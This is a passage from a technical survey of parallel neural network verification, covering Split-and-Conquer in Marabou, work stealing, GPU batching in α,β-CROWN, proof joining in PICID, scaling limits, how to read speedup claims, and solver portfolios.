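The proof counts the nodes of a tree. The root is the original query, each call that times out is an inner node with its N pieces as children, and each call that gets an answer is a leaf. Take N₀ = N first, and let t be the number of inner nodes, including the root. Every node except the root is the child of an inner node, so the total number of nodes is n = Nt + 1. The fraction of inner nodes is therefore

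t/n = (1 − 1/n)/N,

which is less than 1/N. If N₀ is larger than N, the root has some extra children, which makes n larger and the fraction smaller.

This proof counts the root as a call that timed out, although Split-and-Conquer divides the original query without running the solver on it. Counting only real calls gives a shorter argument. There are N₀ calls at first and N more after each timeout, so if t calls time out, the fraction of calls that time out is t/(N₀ + Nt). This is less than 1/N for any N₀, so the condition that N be at most N₀ is unnecessary.

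The bound can fail on a SAT query, because the run may stop before the solver has tried the new pieces. If all four initial parts time out on one worker, which then finds a violating input in the next piece, four of its five calls have timed out.

More importantly, the theorem bounds calls, not CPU time. A call that times out uses its full limit, whereas a call that gets an answer may take almost no time. Suppose that A, B and C take one second each, D times out after 30 seconds, and its four pieces then take one second each. Only one of the eight calls (12.5%) timed out, but it used 30 of the 37 seconds of CPU time (81%). Later timeouts take even longer because the limits grow. With the settings above, a piece that is three re-divisions deep comes after 30 + 45 + 67.5 = 142.5 seconds of runs that timed out on the larger parts containing it.

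### Queues, sharing and stealing

Split-and-Conquer keeps all open parts in one central queue. This is simple, and it works well as long as each part keeps a worker busy for seconds. When parts take a fraction of a millisecond, workers have to wait for access to the queue. Each worker can instead keep its own list of parts, but some lists will run empty before others. To rebalance them, workers with spare parts can give some away (*work sharing*), or idle workers can take parts from others (*work stealing*).

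Work stealing usually gives each worker a double-ended queue. The owner adds and removes parts at one end, and idle workers steal the oldest parts from the other. These are closest to the root of the search tree, so a single theft usually provides plenty of work. In *Distributed Work Stealing for Constraint Solving* (2010), an idle worker takes from the fullest queue in its team, but only if that queue has reached a minimum length. If no queue in the team is long enough, the team's controller requests work from other teams, so the scheme also works across machines. *Shared Memory Parallel Subgraph Enumeration* (2017) keeps the queues private. An idle worker sends a request to a randomly chosen worker, which answers it before starting its next task.

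Taking the newest parts first can also help a verifier solve more queries when it runs on a single thread. Bak and colleagues tested both orders in an early, single-threaded version of their verifier nnenum, on 180 ACAS Xu queries with a ten-minute limit. nnenum pushes a set of inputs through the network one neuron at a time and splits it wherever a neuron can be in either phase. It solved about 120 queries when it always continued with the set that had got furthest, compared with about 90 when it took the least advanced set first. Most of the difference came from SAT queries, because nnenum can find a violation in a set only once that set reaches the output. Continuing with the most advanced set also keeps the list of waiting sets much shorter.

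In the parallel version of nnenum, each thread keeps its own list of parts and regularly reports the list's length. When a thread runs out, the others push some of their parts to a shared global queue. Bak and colleagues call this work stealing, but it is closer to work sharing, because the busy threads give the work away. The overhead was small. On a server with 48 physical cores, nnenum explored 484,555 paths through one network in about 15 seconds, and about 90% of the computation went into propagating sets. A central queue would have had to hand out more than 30,000 paths a second to cover them all.

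Other verifiers use simpler schemes:

- **Marabou** still divides and re-divides a query for idle workers, as Wu and colleagues describe in *Marabou 2.0*. It can also run the whole query on every worker under different random seeds.
- **Marabou with the option `--milp`** tightens the bounds and then passes the whole query to Gurobi, a commercial solver for mixed-integer linear programs, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here a variable that is 0 or 1 stands for each neuron's phase. Any further division of the search happens inside Gurobi.
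- **ReluVal and Neurify** check different pieces of the input region in parallel. Neurify can also solve several linear programs at once.
- **VeriStable**, the verifier in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024), works in rounds. It starts a batch of roughly balanced parts, waits until all have finished, and then collects the conflict clauses they have learned. This avoids having to coordinate workers in the middle of a part, but one slow part delays the whole round.

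No published neural network verifier appears to use true work stealing with double-ended queues, either on one machine or across several, though nnenum comes closest. For verifiers that spend seconds on each part, work stealing would probably gain little over a central queue. It would make more sense for a tool like nnenum running on many machines, where a shared queue would involve network traffic.

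### What a subproblem has to carry

If every worker already has the network and the original query, moving a part to another worker requires sending only the splits that define it. The new worker can recompute everything else. For input splitting on ACAS Xu, the splits amount to ten numbers, a lower and an upper limit for each of the five inputs. For ReLU splitting at depth 20, they are 20 neurons and their phases.

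Sending the bounds as well saves time, because the first worker may have taken a long time to find some of them. A network with 300 neurons has 600 bounds, which is still very little data. The bounds stay valid in any piece of the same part, but not in neighbouring parts of the tree.

nnenum has to send more because it interrupts its parts halfway through the network. Each one includes:

- the layer and neuron it has reached
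- the exact set of values possible at that point
- a simpler set that encloses the exact one, for quick checks
- one concrete point from the set
- the bounds of the neurons in the current layer

On ACAS Xu, the exact set consists of a 50 × 5 matrix, 50 constants, the limits on the five inputs, and one linear constraint for each split so far. This comes to a few hundred numbers. Without them, the new worker would have to repeat the propagation from the input, including the linear programs nnenum solves.

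α,β-CROWN stores far more for each subproblem. It tunes α, the slope of the lower line for an unstable neuron, separately for each neuron, each subproblem and each output condition. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, measured the memory this takes on a digit classifier whose weights fill only 1.5 MB. With 512 subproblems in memory at once, the peak was 212 MB, and with 4,096 it was 1,537 MB. That is about 0.37 MB for each additional subproblem, or a quarter of the size of the whole network. A worker could safely drop the tuned values before passing a subproblem on, but the receiver would have to tune them again.

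Marabou's Split-and-Conquer queue stores only each part and its time limit. This keeps the parts small and independent, but the solver loses whatever it had worked out before a timeout, so Wu and colleagues count calls that time out as wasted.

### Marabou as cloud functions

To use more than one machine, Wu and colleagues also built Split-and-Conquer on gg, a platform that runs a computation as a graph of tasks. Each task is a program that reads files and writes new ones, which contain either its result or more tasks to add to the graph and run before the result is known.

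In gg-Marabou, a task runs the solver on one part with a time limit. If the solver finishes, the task returns the answer. If time runs out, the task splits the part, returns a graph with one new task for each piece, and ends. gg then schedules the new tasks, so Marabou needs no queue of its own and no worker waits for the pieces to be solved. gg can run the tasks as processes on a local machine or as functions on AWS Lambda, an Amazon service that starts small programs on demand and needs little setup.

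With many workers, it helps to divide a hard part into more pieces at once. For p workers, Wu and colleagues used

N = 2^⌊(5 + log₂ p)/3⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. This gives 4 pieces for 4 workers, 8 for 16 and 16 for 1,000. The first time limit was 5 seconds.

On five hard UNSAT queries from ACAS Xu, gg-Marabou took about as long as Marabou's ordinary threads with the same number of workers, whether it ran as local processes or cloud functions. The comparison used between 4 and 16 workers. Starting a task and passing files adds little time when each task may run for five seconds or more. The same overhead would be far too large for nnenum's parts, because one core handles several hundred of them a second. The section "Where more workers stop helping" covers gg-Marabou's performance with up to 1,000 workers.

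### Bounding many subproblems at once on a GPU

A graphics processor (GPU) is fast at applying the same operation to many sets of numbers at once. This suits bound propagation well, because all the subproblems of a query use the same weights and differ only in their bounds and splits. α,β-CROWN therefore works through the search tree in batches:

1. Take up to n open subproblems.
2. Split each of them in two.
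3. Stack all the resulting parts into one large array and compute their bounds in a single pass through the network.
4. Drop the parts that are now UNSAT and put the others back.

This is practical because β-CROWN does not need a separate linear program for each part. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the library the tool runs on can handle up to hundreds of thousands of subproblems in one pass. Memory limits the number. Each subproblem of the digit classifier takes 0.37 MB, so a 48 GB card would hold about 130,000 of them.

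Uneven parts are much less of a problem when a GPU processes subproblems in batches. Each subproblem in a batch goes through the same matrix multiplications, so one that is hard to prove doesn't delay the others, though it adds more subproblems to later rounds. The GPU is partly idle at the start of the search, when there are few subproblems. The number of open subproblems can at most double in each round, so filling a batch of 4,096 takes at least 12 rounds. A query that needs only a few dozen subproblems therefore gains little from batching.

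Subproblems in the same batch can't use each other's results until the next round. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) extends α,β-CROWN to reuse those results in later rounds. For example, if a subproblem in which neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive turns out to be UNSAT, the verifier can add the constraint z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1 to all the others, where zᵢ is 1 if neuron i is active and 0 if it is inactive. Each subproblem has already fixed different neurons, so adapting such constraints to each one would take too long. Zhou and colleagues instead changed the bound computation so that the whole batch can share a single set of constraints.

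Less work has been done on dividing a search among several GPUs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used two GPUs to save memory rather than time. Each GPU stored half of the weights and fetched the other half when needed. For wide networks, this reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% when the verifier only computed bounds. It saved no memory during branch and bound on the digit classifier, because the tuned values of α take up nearly all the memory and each GPU still held all of them. They leave dividing the search to speed it up for future work.

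In early runs by Vorobyov and Ilyushin, two GPUs seemed to have a 27-fold advantage over one. This was an artefact, because the two versions were processing different sets of subproblems. The single-GPU version enlarged its batches automatically and pruned within each round, while the two-GPU version did neither. They added a setting that gives both versions the same workload.

Some specialised verifiers use several GPUs. *FocusBranch* (2026) verifies networks against attacks that can change only a limited number of pixels, and its main results come from four GPUs. It plans its search by sampling, with a fixed number of samples per GPU, so on one GPU it takes a quarter as many samples and its plans are less reliable. A comparison of one GPU with four would therefore reflect the worse plans as well as the reduced computing power. CoVerD, an earlier verifier for the same kind of attack, avoids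 this by dividing the same workload among the available GPUs.

### Combining the answers

Once a worker finds a violating input, the others can stop. The violation is easy to check by running the input through the network, and this check doesn't depend on the other workers' progress or mistakes.

How soon a solver finds a violating input depends largely on luck. Bak and colleagues list nnenum's times with one thread and with twelve, on a laptop with six physical cores. On every UNSAT query that one thread finished within the time limit but took at least 45 seconds to solve, the wall-clock speedup was between 4.4 and 5.1. On SAT queries the speedup varied widely. The time for one query fell from 61 seconds to 1, another fell only from 26 to 21, and a third rose from 2 to 5. With more threads, nnenum visits the parts in a different order, so it may reach a violating input much earlier or somewhat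 later. A speedup averaged over SAT queries is therefore a poor measure of how well a tool divides its work.

To answer UNSAT, the program has to count the parts without an answer, as in the last column of the table. The count starts at N₀, falls by one for each UNSAT part, and rises by N − 1 whenever a part is divided into N pieces. The query is UNSAT when the count reaches zero. An empty queue is not enough, because workers may still be solving parts they took from it. In the four-worker example, the queue is empty from the start because the workers have taken all four parts. A program that answered UNSAT whenever a worker found the queue empty would do so after ten seconds, with D still unsolved.

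A worker that crashes is dangerous for the same reason. If its part disappears from the records, the division has a gap. A part on which the solver runs out of memory or gives up must also stay open, and the program can divide it as it would after a timeout.

General job schedulers can handle lost workers. The scheduler in *A Scalable Pipeline for LLM-Teacher Distillation Labeling* (2026), built for a different purpose, records when a worker claims a task. If the task runs too long (60 seconds in the reported runs), the scheduler presumes the worker has failed and makes the task available again. If the worker was only slow, the scheduler discards its late result.

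This would carry over well to Split-and-Conquer, where every part already has a time limit, so a worker that is well past it has probably crashed. Solving a part twice is harmless unless it is also counted twice, because the count of open parts could then reach zero while one is still open. The program should therefore keep a list of named parts rather than just a count. No published description of a neural network verifier appears to include such a recovery scheme, so anyone running a long query on unreliable machines should check what the tool does when a worker crashes.

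### Joining the proofs of separate workers

A verifier can write a proof that lets another program check that every part was covered. Marabou 2.0 could not yet produce proofs in parallel mode when Wu and colleagues described it in 2024. In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) added parallel proof production in a verifier that combines Marabou with CaDiCaL, a solver for Boolean logic.

PICID divides a query into parts, which workers take from a shared queue. Each part gets its own Boolean solver and its own proof writer, and all the writers add their steps to one shared file. If a worker finds a violating input, PICID deletes the file, since the input itself proves the violation. If all parts are UNSAT, one worker adds the final steps that join their proofs.

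Suppose that PICID has divided a query by the phases of two neurons, a and b. The four proofs then end in these statements:

- a is inactive or b is inactive (from the part where both are active)
- a is inactive or b is active
- a is active or b is inactive
- a is active or b is active

The first two imply that a is inactive in any violating input, and the last two imply that it is active. It can't be both, so no violating input exists. If a worker had crashed and its statement were missing, the contradiction would not follow and the checker would reject the proof. The final steps therefore confirm that the parts cover the whole query and that each has an answer.

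This works only if "a is active" means the same thing in all four proofs. Marabou normally simplifies a query before solving it, which merges and renumbers variables. If each worker simplified its own part, the proofs could no longer be combined. PICID therefore simplifies the query once, before dividing it, and the workers don't simplify their parts again.

The proof does not cover that first simplification, so an error there would go unnoticed. The proof can also be missing individual steps. Marabou works in floating point, and when a step fails its own check, PICID marks it as a "hole" that another tool has to fill. An independent checker that uses exact arithmetic accepted more than 99% of the proofs. PICID gave a wrong answer on one query, and the proof for that query showed which steps could have caused the error.

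## Where more workers stop helping

Sixteen cores can work together on one query or separately on sixteen. Working together shortens the wait for a particular answer (*latency*), while working separately usually gives more answers per hour (*throughput*). On 82 UNSAT queries from ACAS Xu, Isac and colleagues' verifier PICID averaged 226 seconds per query without splitting and 128 seconds when it split each query across 16 cores. At that rate, solving all 82 one after another with splitting would take almost three hours. Giving each core its own query would take about 20 minutes, provided that no single query ran much longer than that.

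With a thousand independent queries, it is therefore usually best to run one per core. Splitting a query still helps if there are fewer queries than cores, or if someone is waiting for one particular answer. It can also help if memory is short, since 16 separate runs may need 16 times the memory of one. Isac and colleagues allowed 32 GB per run, so 16 runs could need up to 512 GB.

Splitting also helps with the few hard queries left at the end of a large batch. Suppose that 100 cores have 1,000 queries to solve, of which 990 take 20 seconds and ten take two hours. With one core per query, the batch takes two hours, and 90 of the cores are idle for nearly all of that time. It is faster to run every query on one core with a one-minute limit, which takes about three and a half minutes, and then split the ten unfinished queries across all the cores. Even if splitting doubles the work, those ten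 take another 24 minutes.

### A thousand cloud workers

To test how far one query can be parallelized, Wu and colleagues ran gg-Marabou, the cloud version of Split-and-Conquer, with 4 to 1,000 workers on AWS Lambda. They used five UNSAT queries from ACAS Xu, among the hardest that Marabou could solve in under two hours on four cores. Because network delays vary, they ran each query three times at each setting and took the median, then averaged the medians over the five queries.

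The run time fell steadily as workers were added, up to more than a hundred, and the curve flattened only once runs took a few minutes. The steady part has a constant slope on logarithmic axes, so each doubling of the workers divides the time by the same factor, but that factor need not be two. If it were 1.8, going from 4 to 128 workers would make a run 19 times faster, instead of the 32 times that a factor of two would give.

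The speedup was bound to flatten somewhat, because Split-and-Conquer re-divides a part only after it times out. With perfect scaling, a query that takes two hours on four workers would take 288 seconds on 100 workers and 29 seconds on 1,000. But if the first time limit is 5 seconds and each later one is 1.5 times as long, a part produced by four successive re-divisions can't start for about 41 seconds, however many workers are free.

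The experiment is good evidence that a long query with few inputs can make good use of over a hundred workers, but much weaker evidence about other queries. All five queries were on networks with five inputs, and on image networks input splitting had made eight cores perform worse than one. The selection also favoured splitting, because it included only queries that Split-and-Conquer had already solved on four cores. The curve starts at four workers, so it leaves out the extra work that splitting itself causes.

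Benchmarks also become too easy as solvers improve. Balyo, Sanders and Sinz (2015) complained in *HordeSat* that early distributed solvers for Boolean logic had been tested on problems that later sequential solvers could solve easily, so nobody could tell how well the old systems would scale on hard ones. ACAS Xu has been getting easier in the same way. In the tests by Isac and colleagues, the newer verifier NeuralSAT proved 135 ACAS Xu properties in an average of 76 seconds. Runs that short would already be on the flat part of the 2020 curve.

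### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The most useful recent figures come from the same experiment by Isac and colleagues, because they ran PICID both with and without splitting. The averages below cover only queries that every tested version of PICID and Marabou solved.

| Queries | Without splitting | Split across 16 cores | Wall-clock speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, UNSAT | 226 s | 128 s | 1.8 |
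| ACAS Xu, SAT | 241 s | 59 s | 4.1 |
| Cersyve, UNSAT | 64 s | 30 s | 2.2 |
| Cersyve, SAT | 10.6 s | 3.9 s | 2.7 |
| SafeNLP, UNSAT | 18.7 s | 9.2 s | 2.0 |
| SafeNLP, SAT | 1.4 s | 1.3 s | 1.0 |
| MNIST, UNSAT | 75 s | 50 s | 1.5 |
| MNIST, SAT | 845 s | 150 s | 5.6 |

On UNSAT queries, 16 cores made the solver only 1.5 to 2.2 times faster on average. These averages include only queries solved both with and without splitting, so they leave out the ones on which splitting helped most. Within the 90-minute limit, PICID proved 110 ACAS Xu properties with splitting and 95 without it. The networks were also small, with at most 1,024 neurons.

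There is less evidence about GPUs. *FocusBranch* compares its verifier with its main competitor, CoVerD+top-t-GP, on one GPU without batching or parallel workers. On convolutional image classifiers, FocusBranch was 1.1 times faster, down from 11.5 times in the main experiment with four GPUs. Most of the larger advantage had come from batching, which the competitor does not support, rather than from a better search. On fully connected networks, FocusBranch was still 5.5 times faster. But the test changed the number of GPUs, the number of workers and the batch size together, so it doesn't show how speed scales with any one of them.

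Vorobyov and Ilyushin did compare one GPU with two, but they measured memory use. Besides storing half the weights on each GPU, they tried dividing the computation within each layer. This halved peak memory on a very wide network, from 26.8 to 13.5 GB. On a six-layer digit classifier, however, dividing the computation loosened one bound by 792, because the method falls back on interval arithmetic for some layers. Such bounds remain correct but would be of little use in a search.

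In these two years, no one appears to have published measurements of a single search run on increasing numbers of GPUs or machines. Wu and colleagues' five queries are still the main evidence for what happens beyond a few dozen workers.

### The longest part and the extra work

Suppose a query is divided into parts that take 10,800 seconds in total, and the longest part takes 120 seconds and can't be divided further. No number of workers can finish in less than 120 seconds, so the speedup can't exceed 10,800/120 = 90. Reaching that limit takes at least 90 workers, and with exactly 90, none can be idle before the query is finished.

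The limit is tighter if the 120 seconds are a step that has to run alone, such as simplifying the query before dividing it. By Amdahl's law, the total time with p workers is then 120 + 10,680/p seconds, so the speedup is 45 with 90 workers and 83 with 1,000. *Assessing the Effectiveness of (Parallel) Branch-and-bound Algorithms* (Maher, Ralphs and Shinano, 2021) describes the usual way around this, which is to enlarge the task as workers are added. A verification team could do this by checking larger regions or more queries.

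The second limit is the work that splitting adds. If solving all the parts takes w times as much CPU time as solving the undivided query, p workers can give a speedup of at most p/w. The ratio was about 2 in Wu and colleagues' eight-core runs on ACAS Xu, and between 7 and 11 for PICID's UNSAT queries. These figures overstate w because they count idle cores as busy, but a user who has reserved the cores pays for the idle ones too.

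The next table applies both limits to a query that takes 10,800 seconds undivided, with w = 2 and a longest part of 120 seconds.

| Workers | Time at least | Speedup at most | Worker-hours reserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 s | 4 | 6 |
| 32 | 675 s | 16 | 6 |
| 180 | 120 s | 90 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 120 s | 90 | 33 |

Beyond 180 workers, adding more raises the cost without reducing the time. In practice, w also tends to grow with the number of parts, so actual results would tend to be worse than the later rows show.

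Adding workers can make a query slower, because the solver can't return UNSAT until the slowest part finishes. Suppose a query takes 100 seconds undivided, and each part has a 90% chance of taking 10 seconds and otherwise takes 200. With two parts on two workers, the average wait is 46 seconds. With eight parts on eight workers, if the smaller parts are no easier, there is a 57% chance that at least one is slow, and the average wait is 118 seconds. Re-dividing slow parts reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

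Solvers for other kinds of logic have run into the same problem. Balyo and colleagues cite a proof that, unless the division is ideal, there are always cases in which plain partitioning increases the expected time. *Partitioning Strategies for Distributed SMT Solving* (2023) reports a better result for SMT solvers, which decide formulas that combine logic with, for example, arithmetic. A mixture of partitioning strategies clearly beat running several unsplit solvers side by side, and it kept its lead as the number of partitions increased. *Parallel SMT Solving via Dynamic Partitioning, Core-Guided Pruning, and Backbone Detection* (2026) also notes that the partitions have to be good for partitioning to help.

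### What a thousand workers add to the depth of a search

If each level of splits doubles the number of subproblems, 1,000 workers can search about ten levels deeper than one worker in the same time, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A million workers could search about 20 levels deeper. If one worker can search to a certain depth in an hour, and the proof needs another 20 levels, 1,000 workers would take about 1,050 hours, or six weeks.

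Doubling is the worst case for two-way splits because it assumes the bounds never prune anything. Adding levels at a growth rate of g, the average number of open subproblems that each open subproblem leaves at the next level, p workers add log p/log g levels. If g is 1.5, 1,000 workers add 17 levels.

Reducing g often helps more than adding workers. Over 30 levels, tighter bounds that lower g from 2 to 1.5 reduce the number of subproblems on the last level by a factor of about 5,600. Even if these bounds take a hundred times longer to compute, the total work is still much smaller. *Fit-LRP* (2026), a recent example, optimises the final bound exactly with linear programming. Although this runs on CPUs, it can outperform leading GPU-based branch and bound on the hardest queries because it needs far fewer subproblems.

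Current methods show this growth, but nobody has proved that it is unavoidable. A future algorithm might avoid it, and the estimate of ten levels would then no longer apply.

### Filling the workers and the memory

A search starts with one query, so most workers have nothing to do at first. If gg-Marabou begins with 16 parts and every part times out, it has 256 parts after 5 seconds and 4,096 after 12.5 seconds. Until then, most of a thousand workers are idle. This delay matters in a 30-second run but hardly at all in an hour-long one. Cutting the query into 1,000 parts at the start avoids the wait, but it may add work to a query that a few workers could have finished quickly.

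GPU batches have the same problem. If a search starts from one subproblem and the number doubles each round, a batch of 4,096 takes 12 rounds to fill. A search that ends after those 12 rounds has used only 8% of the available places, compared with 73% after 40 rounds, assuming that enough subproblems stay open.

A verifier can fill the batch sooner by making several splits at once. α,β-CROWN appears to do this in Vorobyov and Ilyushin's ReLU-splitting runs, where it went through 49,888 subproblems in ten rounds with batches of 4,096. Ten rounds of doubling would produce at most 2,046 subproblems from a single starting point, or 18,414 from nine (one for each wrong digit). Some of the extra subproblems may be unnecessary, because the bounds might have settled their parent without a split, so high GPU use does not necessarily mean fast progress towards an answer.

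Memory use also grows with batch size, almost proportionally in α,β-CROWN. *A GPU-accelerated Nonlinear Branch-and-Bound Framework for Sparse Linear Models* (2026) reports that, for a different kind of problem, processing 100 nodes at a time instead of one raised peak memory by only 32%, because the nodes share most of their data. α,β-CROWN can't easily share data this way while it tunes separate slopes for every subproblem.

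Those slopes also make it slow to move work between machines. The batch of 4,096 occupied about 1.5 GB, which takes 1.2 seconds to send over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If a GPU can bound the batch in less time than that, sending it to another machine saves no time.

### Facts that stay with one worker

A sequential solver that learns from its search can use each discovery for the rest of the run, but with separate workers, a discovery often helps only the worker that made it. Suppose it takes 30 seconds to find out that two neurons can't both be inactive. If 16 workers each need this fact and don't share it, they spend a total of 480 seconds of CPU time finding it. This repeated work is one reason w grows with the number of workers.

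Zhou and colleagues point out that ordinary branch and bound loses such facts even on one machine, because a finished branch passes nothing on to the open ones. PICID's workers each learn conflict clauses but don't exchange them. This may also have lengthened the proofs on the shared ACAS Xu queries, where checking a proof took 288 seconds on average with splitting and 114 without. Isac and colleagues suspect that the workers' separate proofs repeat much of the same reasoning.

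Workers that stop to exchange facts may have to wait for the slowest among them, which *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* identifies as a major obstacle to parallel solving. HordeSat, which runs many Boolean solvers at once, never makes its solvers wait, so some shared clauses get lost. Each process still has to filter the clauses it receives. About once a second, it sends the others a message of 1,500 integers, so with 1,000 processes, each one receives 1.5 million integers, or about 6 MB, per round. HordeSat therefore gives priority to short clauses, which rule out more combinations of values.

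More generally, according to Maher and colleagues, making a solver better on one core very often makes it scale worse. For example, if one verifier takes 1,000 seconds on one core and 20 seconds on 100 cores, its speedup is 50. If another takes 50 seconds and 10 seconds, its speedup is only 5, yet it is faster in both settings. Speedup measures how well a tool uses more workers, so it can't be used to choose between tools.

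### Speedups greater than the number of workers

On SAT queries, eight workers can be more than eight times as fast as one. Suppose a query has eight parts. The first seven each take 100 seconds to prove UNSAT, and the last contains a violating input that the solver finds after 5 seconds. One worker that takes the parts in order needs 705 seconds. Eight workers start all the parts at once and finish in 5 seconds, a speedup of 141. If the violating input had been in the first part, one worker would also have finished in 5 seconds, and the speedup would have been 1.

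The speedup was 141 rather than the expected 8 because the search order was better, not because the workers became more efficient. One core could have used a better order too. A single worker switching between the eight parts, giving each a second at a time, would have found the input after about 40 seconds, and the eight workers were 8 times faster than that. *The Shape of the Search Tree for the Maximum Clique Problem* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion about a standard problem on graphs. Speedups beyond the number of workers came from the changed order, which usually mattered more than how evenly the workers shared the load.

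A changed search order can also make a parallel search far slower than a sequential one. *Replicable Parallel Branch and Bound Search* (2017) describes such cases in optimisation, where each good solution helps prune the rest of the tree and the parallel search reaches a good one later. In verification, a violating input ends the search, so the order matters mainly for SAT queries. For an UNSAT query, a solver that learns nothing during the search and splits by a fixed rule has to visit the same tree in any order.

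Speedups above p on UNSAT queries therefore need another explanation. The parts may have been easier in total than the original query, so that w is below 1. One worker solving the same parts in turn would then also have been faster than one worker solving the original query, and this is the fairer baseline. *A Note on Parallel Algorithmic Speedup Bounds* (2011) likewise attributes apparent scaling beyond p to a poorly chosen baseline.

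Average speedups on SAT queries mislead because a few lucky cases dominate them. If four queries have a speedup of 1 and a fifth has 141, the arithmetic mean is 29, the geometric mean is 2.7 and the median is 1. *A Parallel Linear Temporal Logic Tableau* (2017), which describes a program that tests formulas about events over time, reports large mean speedups on satisfiable formulas but medians close to 1. With 128 parallel jobs and a limit of one second, the program solved 176 formulas. The sequential version solved the same number in 15 seconds each, so the parallel version used far more CPU time for the same result.

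### How to read a speedup claim

1. Find out what the baseline was. Isac and colleagues report that PICID with splitting was 4 to 10.2 times faster on UNSAT queries, but this is relative to Marabou. Compared with PICID itself without splitting, it was 1.5 to 2.2 times faster. The ideal baseline is the best available solver on one core, with the same solver unsplit as a second comparison.

2. Count the cores, GPUs and memory on each side. In the main experiment by Wu and colleagues, the sequential solver had one core and 8 GB, and the parallel versions had eight cores and 64 GB. If a tool solves more queries with 16 cores in 90 minutes, it is worth asking how many it would solve with one core in 24 hours, which is the same amount of CPU time.

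3. Check how timeouts enter the average. PICID's average time over all the UNSAT queries it solved on ACAS Xu hardly changed with splitting, from 631 to 618 seconds, because the split version also solved 15 harder ones. The average over shared queries fell by 43%, but it leaves those 15 out. Counting each timeout as the full limit includes them but understates how long they would really have taken. It is best to have the number solved as well as the times on a common set.

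4. Separate SAT from UNSAT queries. For SAT queries, look for the median as well as the mean.

5. Ask for the total CPU time. A run that keeps 1,000 workers busy for three minutes uses 50 hours of it, whereas two hours on four cores uses eight. The faster run may still be worth the money, but not for a batch of a thousand queries.

6. Look at how hard the queries were and who selected them. Maher and colleagues note that a fair test needs queries that every solver can finish on one or a few cores but that are not too easy, and that these are difficult to find. A set of very easy queries makes any parallel method look useless, while a set selected because splitting had worked on it makes splitting look better than it is.

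7. See whether repeated runs agree. On one network, *FocusBranch* verified 15 images without parallelism and its competitor 18. When the experimenters repeated the test with the same settings, the results were 18 and 12.

8. Include everything the user has to wait for, such as planning, starting the machines and checking the proof. On the shared UNSAT queries from ACAS Xu, PICID took about 340 seconds per query for solving and checking without splitting, and about 416 seconds with it. A user who needs the checked proof would have got it sooner from the unsplit solver.

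## Running several solvers on the same query

Splitting a query helps little if the solver is poorly suited to it. Extra cores can instead run a *portfolio*, in which several solvers, or several settings of one solver, start on the whole query at once. The program takes the first answer and stops the other runs. This saves time because different solvers are slow on different queries.

### Three solvers and five queries

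In this invented example, each solver has one core and a limit of 1,000 seconds per query.

| Query | Solver A | Solver B | Solver C | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 s | 30 s | timeout | 10 s |
| 2 | 150 s | 100 s | 700 s | 100 s |
| 3 | 300 s | 200 s | 600 s | 200 s |
| 4 | timeout | 400 s | 20 s | 20 s |
| 5 | 500 s | timeout | 50 s | 50 s |
| Total, with timeouts as 1,000 s | 1,960 s | 1,730 s | 2,370 s | 380 s |

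The best single solver is B, which takes 1,730 seconds and does not solve query 5. Running only the fastest solver for each query would take 380 seconds on one core, but this requires knowing in advance which solver is fastest. Without that knowledge, the portfolio solves all five queries in the same 380 seconds of wall-clock time on three cores, using 3 × 380 = 1,140 seconds of CPU time. B takes 4.6 times as much wall-clock time as the portfolio and 1.5 times as much CPU time.

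The CPU saving comes entirely from queries 4 and 5. On query 3 the user waits 200 seconds either way, and the portfolio uses three times as much CPU time. In general, running k solvers in parallel uses less CPU time than running one of them alone only if the fastest takes less than 1/k as long as that one.

Running solvers B and C together would take 400 seconds of wall-clock time and 800 seconds of CPU time. Adding solver A shortens the wait by only 20 seconds and uses another 340 seconds of CPU time. Although C has the worst total of the three, it is the best solver to pair with B.

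### Which answers to accept

Any solver in the portfolio may answer first, so one unsound solver can make the whole portfolio unreliable, especially if it is fast. The program can check a SAT answer, but it usually has to accept an UNSAT answer without checking it.

SobolBox, one of the tools in the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, samples the input region and uses optimisation to estimate the range of the outputs. If that range contains no forbidden outputs, it returns UNSAT, but the true range may be wider, so this answer may be wrong. A portfolio could safely use SobolBox's counterexamples and ignore its UNSAT answers. If an incomplete solver returns "unknown", or any solver crashes, only that solver's run should end.

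### From one tuned setting to several

A portfolio can consist of copies of one solver with different settings. The ReLU network verifiers MIPVerify and Venus both turn a query into mixed-integer linear programs and pass them to Gurobi. The verifiers' developers had left Gurobi on its default settings. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) describes experiments, first published in 2022, that tuned 62 of Gurobi's parameters for these two verifiers.

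A program called SMAC tuned the solver's settings automatically. SMAC runs the solver with one setting on a few training queries and records the time. It then fits a statistical model that predicts how long untried settings would take, tests a promising one, and repeats this until it reaches its time limit.

A single tuned setting was not enough. One setting was 500 times faster than the default on one query and then timed out on another that the default could solve. No single setting significantly improved the average CPU time. König therefore used Hydra, a procedure that builds a portfolio one setting at a time:

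1. Start with an empty portfolio.
2. Let SMAC search for the setting that would most improve the portfolio. On each training query, a candidate counts with its own time if it beats the current portfolio, and with the portfolio's time if it doesn't.
3. Add the best setting found.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds, or until the portfolio stops improving.

Under the scoring in step 2, a candidate is not penalized for timing out on a query that another member already solves quickly. If A, B and C in the table were settings, Hydra would first choose B, with a total of 1,730 seconds. Adding A would reduce the total to 1,210 seconds and adding C would reduce it to 400, so Hydra would choose C next, even though C performs poorly on its own.

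König built each portfolio in four rounds, each with two 24-hour runs of the configuration tool SMAC, for a total of 192 hours. König then dropped any setting that did not help on a separate set of queries and gave each remaining setting one core.

### What the tuned portfolios saved

The tests covered ACAS Xu and two MNIST digit classifiers, one of which its developers had trained to be robust. For each classifier, König used 184 queries for tuning and 9,816 for testing. Every method had the same budget of CPU time per query, which for MIPVerify was 38,400 seconds. These are MIPVerify's results on the robust classifier:

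| Gurobi settings | Cores | Wall-clock limit | Timeouts | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 32 | 1,200 s | 21.3% | 39,772 |
| Default | 4 | 9,600 s | 17.7% | 22,065 |
| Default | 1 | 38,400 s | 17.7% | 20,117 |
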